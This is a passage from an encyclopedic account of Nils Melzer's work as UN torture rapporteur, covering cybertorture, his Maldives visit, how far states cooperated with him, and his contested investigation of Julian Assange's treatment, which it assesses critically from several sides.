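Melzer's most far-reaching view was that mental harm should be enough to count as torture even if the victim feels no suffering. Drugs or technology might one day let a torturer destroy someone's personality while suppressing the distress or the memory of it. His view has support in an inter-American treaty, which covers methods meant to obliterate the personality even if they cause no pain or anguish. But that treaty applies only in the Americas, the UN convention requires "pain or suffering", and the Committee against Torture had not settled the question.

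### Cybertorture

Melzer wrote more tentatively about digital technology. In about a page of the same report, he explored "in a preliminary manner" whether cybertorture was conceivable and what it might involve.

Part of the passage describes digital tools used in familiar forms of torture. Interrogators receive surveillance data and instructions, torturers circulate videos to intimidate others, and guards operate stun belts by remote control. Existing legal concepts cover these uses. They are harder to apply when a state torments someone entirely through online threats, harassment, surveillance or public shaming.

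Melzer argued that the targets of such a campaign often have no effective defence or escape, and that their powerlessness is comparable to that of people in physical custody. Not knowing who is behind it may make them feel more helpless, much as a blindfold does. He cited studies linking online bullying to anxiety, depression and a higher risk of suicide, and reasoned that a systematic government campaign could be worse. "Arguably", he concluded, it "may well inflict levels of anxiety, stress, shame and guilt" that count as severe mental suffering.

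The studies are only indirect evidence, because they concern bullying in fairly small settings, and one of them reviews research on children and young people. The comparison with custody is also open to dispute, because a person attacked online can switch off the telephone, while a prisoner cannot leave his cell. But switching it off would not end the surveillance or stop a smear campaign from reaching his employer and neighbours. Melzer named companies and organised criminals as possible perpetrators, but under the convention their attacks are torture only if an official is involved or acquiesces, and online anonymity makes the official's role hard to prove.

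His recommendations to states list online bullying among the situations that can make a victim powerless, but do not use the word "cybertorture". He recommended more generally that the interpretation of the ban on torture "should evolve in line with new challenges and capabilities", and named artificial intelligence, robotics and neurotechnology among the fields to monitor.

### Reactions to the report

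The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed the idea of torturous environments. Its statement to the Council, *43rd session of the Human Rights Council Item 3* (2020), asked Melzer whether state vilification of human rights defenders, including online, could count as psychological torture. Evidence of scholarly interest is thin. A 2020 conference paper, *Cyber-torture as a new threat to human rights in digital age*, repeats parts of his passage almost word for word, so it suggests that the idea circulated but is hardly an independent endorsement.

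Governments gave Melzer little feedback on his reports. In 2021 he asked all 193 UN member states how they had used them, and he recorded seven replies. Only one state called the report on psychological torture relevant to its situation, mainly for research and raising awareness. Another pointed out that its criminal code already covered mental suffering. Melzer then held an online meeting, which 20 states attended. Only Denmark and Guatemala spoke. The others kept their microphones off even when he asked whether they wanted a searchable database of the reports.

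Melzer concluded that 99 per cent of states did not seem to regard psychological torture as relevant to them. This overstates the evidence, because he counted every government that had not answered his questionnaire as if it had called the subject irrelevant, when a foreign ministry may not answer because it is short of staff. The lack of replies does show that he had failed to interest most governments in discussing his work.

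It is unclear whether later rapporteurs or other UN bodies have taken up cybertorture. Melzer's successor, Alice Jill Edwards, presented a charter of rights for survivors of torture in her report to the Council (Edwards, 2026).

### The Maldives, November 2019

Melzer visited the Maldives from 17 to 24 November 2019 at the government's invitation. According to *Visit to Maldives* (Melzer, 2020), he and his team went to eight islands and ten places of detention, where they privately interviewed prisoners they chose themselves. He met ministers, judges, the heads of the police and prisons, activists and survivors, and looked at a random sample of police records. At one prison, staff had quarantined a detainee with a skin condition and forbidden him to touch anyone. A forensic doctor whom Melzer had brought examined the detainee and found that the condition was not contagious.

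The country's Anti-Torture Act of 2013 makes torture a separate crime and lists examples of physical and psychological torture. Melzer reported that supervisory bodies had since received several hundred complaints of torture and other ill-treatment, yet the authorities had never held an official accountable, and no victim had received redress, not even an official acknowledgement. The Prosecutor General's office routinely dismissed cases for lack of evidence. Melzer said at his closing press briefing that this suggested either a grave fault in how the authorities investigated or "a complete lack of political will" (*UN special rapporteur concerned over ‘near-complete impunity’ for torture*, Maldives Independent, 2019).

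The rest of his report helps explain why evidence was scarce. The police kept no records of people they held for less than 24 hours, and detention centres had too few working cameras. The country had no forensic experts who worked independently of the police, and nobody carried out autopsies there. Prison officers read inmates' written complaints and decided whether to pass them on. Melzer did not say whether this system was meant to protect violent officers or had arisen through neglect.

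Melzer found prisons holding up to 190 per cent of their capacity, which officials calculated by counting beds. Some inmates had a square metre of space or less, against a recommended minimum of 3.4 square metres. He judged the conditions cruel, inhuman or degrading, and wrote that they might be torture if they were imposed intentionally and for a purpose. In Maafushi prison he inspected a new building for hangings, with gallows and a funeral vehicle, though the Maldives had observed a moratorium on executions since 1953.

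Melzer recommended that the Maldives abolish the time limit for prosecuting torture and have independent investigators look into every allegation. He wanted complaint boxes that only outside inspectors could open, independent medical examinations, and police training in how to question suspects without coercion. He asked for prisoners to have at least an hour a day in the fresh air and more contact with their families, and for greater use of alternatives to prison. He also called for an end to the death penalty and corporal punishment, and for the removal or conversion of the execution building. A few recommendations, such as preventive bodies "in all provinces" and trials for crimes against humanity under earlier regimes, would fit Argentina better and may be left over from the report on his visit there.

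The Maldives accepted the UN procedure for individual torture complaints a month after Melzer's visit, and in 2020 it confirmed by law that its human rights commission may communicate with international bodies. His visit may have helped, but the government was already planning extensive reforms when he arrived. It also proposed a follow-up visit, which the pandemic prevented.

### How often governments cooperated

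Few governments were as welcoming as the Maldives. Melzer assessed how states had responded to his letters and visit requests between November 2016 and October 2020.

| Request | Total | No reply | Partial cooperation | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters about alleged torture | 512 | 186 | 278 | 48 |
| Requests to visit | 58 | 33 | 13 | 12 |

About one letter in ten therefore received what he considered a satisfactory answer. To meet his high standard, a government had to answer promptly and in full, and show that it had begun all the steps that international law requires to prevent, investigate, prosecute and redress the abuse. "Partial" cooperation covered every other reply, down to a bare acknowledgement of receipt. Melzer was judging replies to his own letters, and another assessor might have been more generous. But governments left more than a third of the letters unanswered,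 and that figure does not depend on how strictly he judged the replies.

Some states that replied attacked the UN experts as biased or politically motivated. More often, they denied the allegations without giving evidence, or said that they could not comment on a case before the courts. Melzer rejected this last excuse because the ban on torture binds judges and intelligence services as well as ministers. He reserved the phrase "sophisticated pretence" for states that keep independent inspectors out while describing careful investigations in which the allegations always prove false.

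Only 31 governments answered a questionnaire for the report, and almost all described their cooperation as full or said they were open to dialogue. Six said they had never received a letter from Melzer, although UN records showed that they had. A few raised practical difficulties, such as too little time or staff to investigate every allegation within 60 days.

Thirty-three governments ignored Melzer's requests to visit, including 15 of the 126 member states that had issued a standing invitation to all UN experts on particular themes. In his last report, he wrote that 85 per cent of his visit requests had not met with full cooperation, but his own figures give about 80 per cent.

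Melzer called the situation "dysfunctional" and said that it had been stable for 35 years. The first rapporteur had written to 33 governments and heard back from 11. Melzer concluded that only "a groundbreaking change of attitude" by all states would reverse it. He attributed their behaviour to the same unconscious denial that he had described in 2020. Denial may explain why some officials cannot believe that their own police torture people, but it is a less convincing explanation for the states he accused of sophisticated pretence, since they seem to know what they are hiding.

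Melzer told the Human Rights Council in March 2021 that the ban on torture required the courage to face uncomfortable truths "right there at home", as UN News (2021) reported. He also proposed that the UN human rights office lead work on common standards for measuring cooperation with all its experts. He said that most of the 449 letters he sent that year had again received no reply or an unsatisfactory one.

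## The Julian Assange investigation

Melzer's best-known dispute with governments concerned Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks. In 2010 WikiLeaks published secret American files, including a video of a US helicopter crew killing people in Baghdad and about 76,000 documents on the war in Afghanistan. That August two women went to the Swedish police, and prosecutors began investigating Assange for sexual offences, which he has always denied. British courts approved his extradition to Sweden. In June 2012 he took refuge in Ecuador's embassy in London because he feared Sweden would send him on to the United States.

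Ecuador withdrew Julian Assange's asylum on 11 April 2019. British police arrested him, and a judge convicted him the same day of breaking his bail conditions. He later received a 50-week prison sentence. The United States asked Britain to extradite him, and in May it added 17 charges under the Espionage Act of 1917, which brought the maximum sentence to 175 years.

### Two requests and a prison visit

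Assange's lawyers first asked Melzer for help in December 2018, but he declined. In *The Truth about Julian Assange*, an interview for the Swiss magazine Republik (Ryser, 2020), he explained that he had too many other requests and that media coverage had given him the impression that Assange was somehow guilty and wanted to manipulate him. The lawyers asked again in March 2019, when they expected Ecuador to expel their client, and sent a summary of the case with a few key documents. Melzer could not understand why Sweden had investigated a man for rape for nine years without charging him.

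Melzer also received a medical assessment by Sondra Crosby, a physician and professor in Boston. McEvoy (2019) reports in *UN torture expert says Assange’s persecution ‘very similar to historic witch-hunts’* that Melzer agreed to assess Assange after she wrote to him. However, *Nils Melzer on the torture of Julian Assange* (lafleurproductions), a supporter's compendium, reports that she addressed a letter of 8 April to Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, so it is unclear whether she wrote to Melzer directly.

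When the German foreign ministry asked whether the case was part of his mandate, Melzer said it was, because Assange had published evidence of torture, showed symptoms of it himself, and faced extradition to a country with inhumane prison conditions. The first reason is the weakest, since publishing evidence of torture does not make someone a victim of it.

On 9 May 2019 Melzer visited Assange in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London, with the forensic expert Duarte Nuno Vieira and the psychiatrist Pau Pérez-Sales. Melzer talked to Assange in private. He later wrote in *J’accuse…!*, an essay for a Swiss magazine, that the two doctors examined Assange separately and reached the same conclusion. The precise diagnosis is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

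*UN Rapporteur on Torture's Letters to UK, Ecuador, US and Sweden*, a set of extracts published by the campaign group Defend WikiLeaks, gives the findings that Melzer sent to the four governments in late May. Years indoors without sunlight or adequate medical and dental care had damaged Assange's health, senses and cognitive capacity. He had symptoms typical of prolonged, severe stress and anxiety, and his surroundings were likely to cause depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Both doctors thought he urgently needed a psychiatrist he trusted. About nine days after the visit, the prison moved him to its health unit. He had lost a good deal of weight by then.

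Melzer announced his finding of psychological torture on 31 May. UNRIC's *UN expert criticizes States for ‘ganging up’ on Wikileaks’ Assange* reproduces part of his statement, in which he said Assange had all the symptoms typical of "prolonged exposure to psychological torture". The letters had described the symptoms more cautiously, as those of severe stress, and drawn the legal conclusion separately. Their wording was better because doctors can recognise trauma and judge whether a patient's history could have caused it, but whether the treatment was torture also depends on who inflicted it and why.

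### The argument for torture

Melzer attributed Assange's condition to the actions of four states. The replies in the table come from the World Socialist Web Site's *US, Sweden and Britain dismiss UN finding that they tortured Assange* (2019), a strongly pro-Assange account, and from Melzer's interview with Ryser.

| State | Main acts he counted | Reply to his letters |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Kept the suspicion of rape alive in public for almost nine years; refused to guarantee that it would not extradite Assange to the US | The government does not interfere with prosecutors, and the US had made no extradition request to Sweden |
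| Britain | Worked with Swedish prosecutors to keep him confined in the embassy; hampered his defence in prison | Rejected the allegations months later, in a one-page letter |
| Ecuador | Watched and harassed him in the embassy, restricted his visitors, insulted him publicly and ended his asylum without due process | None by late July 2019 |
| United States | Allowed or encouraged public threats and abuse, including calls for his murder | Assange had stayed in the embassy voluntarily, and hostile comments about him were free speech |

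Melzer accused officials in all four countries of taking part in the public abuse or tolerating it. He called the individual acts forms of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment and held that their combined effect was severe enough to be torture.

Melzer concluded that the states' conduct also met the other parts of the legal definition of torture. He inferred intent from how long the abuse had gone on and how closely the governments seemed to work together. He thought their purpose was to punish Assange and frighten anyone who might publish state secrets. A state could be involved by starting the abuse or merely by acquiescing in it. He considered Assange powerless because leaving the embassy would have risked transfer to the United States.

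The United States replied that Assange could have walked out of the embassy at any time, a view that a UN panel, the Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, had already rejected. The risk of extradition was also real, since the United States requested it as soon as British police arrested him. However, extraditing him through Sweden would not have been easy. According to the BBC's *She accused Assange of sexual assault, but is glad he’s now free*, Sweden said that it would need Britain's approval to send him on, and Britain could extradite him itself. The Swedish case may have kept Assange in the embassy, but the United States did not need it to seek his extradition.

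The evidence that the states acted together is uneven. In an email, Britain's Crown Prosecution Service told its Swedish counterpart not to "get cold feet" about the case. This shows that British prosecutors wanted Sweden to continue, but not why. In October 2018, members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Ecuador's president that relations would hardly advance until he handed Assange over. The letter is good evidence of American pressure on Ecuador.

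Melzer also cited leaked emails from Stratfor, a private American security company, that recommended spending 25 years moving Assange from country to country to face charges. The emails are poor evidence of what any government decided. Melzer told Ryser that Stratfor had apparently given this advice to American officials, but in *J'accuse…!* he described the emails as internal.

### Exchanges with the governments

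Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said Melzer was wrong to interfere with British justice through "inflammatory accusations" (Lauria, 2019, *UN Torture Report*). Australia, which Melzer accused of neglecting Assange, its citizen, denied any complicity.

*United Nations Special Rapporteur on Torture, Nils Melzer* lists eight letters that Melzer sent to the four governments between 27 May and 29 October 2019. The last one answered Britain's rejection of his finding, and he released it on 31 December (Grenfell, 2020, *UN rapporteur Nils Melzer condemns Britain’s criminal role in the torture*). By then he was more worried about conditions at Belmarsh. In May he had said that Assange was not in solitary confinement, but he later described him as almost completely isolated for 22 to 23 hours a day. On 1 November he warned that Assange's life might be at risk.

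In September he had sent Sweden about 50 questions on how it had handled the investigation. The government replied in November that it had no further comment. Melzer called this "an admission of guilt" and argued that states acting in good faith almost always want to answer him. His own figures do not support that inference, because few of his letters to governments received an answer that satisfied him. A government may also decline to discuss a criminal case that prosecutors are still investigating.

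Swedish prosecutors dropped the rape investigation on 19 November 2019, about a week after that reply. Melzer said they dropped it because they knew he would not give up. The prosecutors said the evidence had weakened considerably with time, which is plausible nine years after the events.

### The Swedish allegations

One of the women, Anna Ardin, who has since told her story publicly, alleged that Assange deliberately broke a condom during sex. The other, whom legal papers call SW, alleged that he began sex with her without a condom while she was asleep. The time limit for prosecuting Ardin's allegations ran out in 2015. Prosecutors closed SW's case in 2017 because they could not reach Assange, and reopened it after his arrest.

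On 26 June 2019 Melzer published the opinion article *Demasking the Torture of Julian Assange* on Medium after offering it to eleven news organisations without success. In it he explained how he had changed his mind about the case and wrote that the alleged acts did not "have the ring of 'rape' in any language other than Swedish".

In an open letter, human rights lawyers, academics and others called Melzer's article on Assange "unbecoming of a UN mandate-holder". AFP (2019) reported in *UN expert defends controversial Assange article* that the letter had 272 signatures by 2 July. The number eventually passed 300. The signatories accepted that his broader argument about Assange might deserve attention, but objected that his approach to sexual violence was legally wrong, insensitive to victims and harmful to human rights law.

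They had a strong case against that sentence. In 2011 the English High Court, ruling on Assange's extradition to Sweden, said that someone who had done the same things in England would have faced charges.

Melzer told AFP that he regretted causing "misunderstandings" but stood by the substance. He replied to the signatories on 8 July. He still held that the evidence in Sweden gave no basis for a rape investigation and hoped the dispute would not distract from Assange's treatment. The letter's three initiators welcomed his clarification.

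Mark Klamberg, a professor of international law at Stockholm University, disputed a different part of the article in Völkerrechtsblog's *Setting the record straight how detention and indictment works in Sweden* (2019). Melzer had stressed that Sweden never charged Assange. Klamberg explained that English police charge a suspect early, while a Swedish prosecutor issues an indictment only at the end of an investigation, shortly before trial. The authorities had told Assange what they suspected him of, and Swedish courts had reviewed his detention order several times. This answers the point about charges but does not explain why the investigation took so long. Klamberg blamed Assange's absence, while Melzer blamed prosecutors who for years refused to question Assange in London.

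Melzer went further in January 2020, telling Ryser that SW had gone to the police only to find out whether they could make Assange take an HIV test. When she learned that they meant to arrest him for rape, she broke off the interview. She texted a friend that she did not want to accuse him and that the police wanted to get their hands on him. A senior prosecutor soon closed the rape investigation, finding her account credible but seeing no crime in it. A police supervisor then told the officer who had interviewed SW to rewrite the statement, which the officer did without consulting SW. Another prosecutor reopened the case on that basis. Melzer called the statement "a manipulated piece of evidence" from which the authorities had "constructed a story of rape".

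When Ryser asked what the officer had changed, Melzer said that nobody knew, because the new text had overwritten the old one. He inferred from the first prosecutor's decision that the original text had not described a crime. But two prosecutors can disagree about the same facts, so without the original, his claim that SW had described no rape remains an inference.

*UN support for conspiracy theory on Assange rape case*, an article in the Swedish feminist magazine Feministiskt Perspektiv, gives a more ordinary explanation for the rewriting. The officer interviewed SW on a Friday evening and typed up the interview on Monday, when the computer would not accept the correct date. The officer's emails with her supervisor were about how to deal with this. The magazine pointed out that the text messages were known only through Assange and his defence. Melzer writes in his own essay that the lawyers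 transcribed them with the prosecutors' permission and that he took them from a statement by Assange. The messages may well be genuine, but the defence chose which ones to quote.

Claes Borgström, a lawyer for one of the women, called Melzer's account a conspiracy theory and said Melzer had ignored much of the material. Borgström explained that Swedish prosecutors must pursue rape whatever the complainant wants, so SW's reluctance did not make the investigation improper. According to the magazine, three levels of court had found it likely that Assange had committed the acts, at least one of which amounted to rape. The courts made these findings when deciding whether to detain him, so they were not verdicts.

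Melzer had accused the prosecutor of not trying to question Assange before Assange left Sweden in 2010. Assange's Swedish lawyer had already withdrawn that claim in a British court in 2011 and received a warning from the Swedish bar for misleading the court. Melzer conceded to the magazine that this weakened his criticism of the prosecutor, but he did not change his overall view. He said he had to work with the evidence he received, could not contact the individuals, and would admit a mistake if someone showed him better evidence.

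Mårten Schultz, a professor of civil law at Stockholm University, did not accept this defence. He told the magazine that Melzer had ended up in "a kind of Assange camp" and should have checked his information before publishing it in the UN's name. But he agreed that the authorities had named Assange as a suspect too quickly, and thought Sweden should perhaps have done more, much earlier, to move the case forward. Prosecutors did not obtain Assange's answers at the embassy until November 2016.

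In March 2020 one of the two women called on Melzer to resign. She said he was blaming victims by defining how a "proper" rape victim would behave, and that parts of his account were untrue and defamatory. It is unclear whether she was SW, whose statement he said the police had rewritten. Borgström's client told Feministiskt Perspektiv that Assange had denied her a day in court by staying away, and that Melzer's report had become a verdict in the media instead. This client was probably Ardin, because SW had a different lawyer.

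Melzer replied to such criticism that he had never accused the women of conspiring against Assange and that he thought the authorities had used them. According to the magazine, however, one of his letters to Sweden had raised the possibility of a conspiracy that included one of them. Ardin has told the BBC that online abuse and death threats once forced her to leave Sweden. She admires what WikiLeaks published and was glad when Assange went free, but wanted him to face trial for what she says he did to her.

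### *The Trial of Julian Assange*

Melzer's book about the case was published in German as *Der Fall Julian Assange* in April 2021 and in English as *The Trial of Julian Assange* in 2022. He had gathered about 10,000 pages of files, many of them redacted and many obtained through leaks to journalists or freedom of information requests. He called the book "the continuation of diplomacy by other means", according to The Conversation's *A new book argues Julian Assange is being tortured*. He argued that four states had persecuted and tortured Assange for exposing their misconduct, and that their courts and other institutions had failed to stop them.

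Reviews were largely favourable. The German broadcaster DW praised the detail of Melzer's account of the Swedish investigation. The Conversation's reviewer agreed that Sweden's case was thin and that the changing positions of Sweden and Britain had denied Assange due process. Glass, in *Behind closed doors*, thought the book should change readers' minds, as the investigation had changed Melzer's.

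The sharpest criticism of this material came from Swedish writers before the book appeared. In early 2021, Bratt's *Assange, Ardin, and the smear campaign of the millennium* counted Melzer among those who had read only parts of the leaked police file and contributed to a campaign against the women. She confirmed one detail of his account, that Ardin had gone to the police to support SW without meaning to report Assange herself.

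### Extradition, release and the Council of Europe

In January 2021 a London judge refused to extradite Assange because his mental condition and the likely conditions in an American prison made the risk of suicide too high. She rejected his other objections, including those based on free speech. Her ruling supports Melzer's finding that Assange was seriously ill, but she did not find that four governments had deliberately caused his illness. In UN News' *UN human rights expert ‘cautiously’ welcomes UK court’s refusal to extradite*, Melzer criticised this omission and warned that an appeal court might approve the extradition once the United States promised humane treatment, without reviewing the wider issues.

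The High Court accepted such promises in December 2021, and the British government ordered the extradition in June 2022. Melzer's warning had largely come true, although in May 2024 the High Court allowed Assange to appeal on free speech grounds and on whether an American court would disadvantage him as a foreigner.

A plea agreement ended the case before that appeal was heard. In June 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to one charge under the Espionage Act in an American court in the Northern Mariana Islands. The judge sentenced him to the roughly five years he had already spent in Belmarsh, and he went home to Australia. Nobody can now test Melzer's predictions that a jury in Virginia would be biased and that Assange might be "tortured to death" in an American prison. His fear for press freedom is better supported, because the United States did convict a publisher of secret documents under the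 Espionage Act. But a guilty plea does not bind later courts, so journalists still do not know how far the Act reaches.

On 2 October 2024 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, adopted the resolution *The detention and conviction of Julian Assange and their chilling effects* (2024). The vote was 88 to 13 with 20 abstentions, according to Brussels Signal's *Assange was political prisoner says Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe* (2024). The Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly recognises Julian Assange as a ‘political prisoner’* reports that the Assembly held that Assange's treatment justified calling him a "political prisoner". The Assembly also criticised Britain for holding him so long in a high-security prison.

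This is the strongest official support that Melzer's account of political persecution has received. On torture, the resolution recalled his finding, which is weaker than the Assembly making that finding itself, and the Assembly is not a court. Efstathiou, Bardell and colleagues (2024) proposed adding a reference to Melzer's conclusions, but it is unclear whether their amendment passed. The resolution also called on Britain to investigate Assange's treatment. Declassified UK's *UK snubs Council of Europe over Assange inquiry* reports that the British government refused to hold an inquiry. An inquiry could have examined the correspondence between British and Swedish prosecutors, on which much of Melzer's case for a coordinated plan depends.
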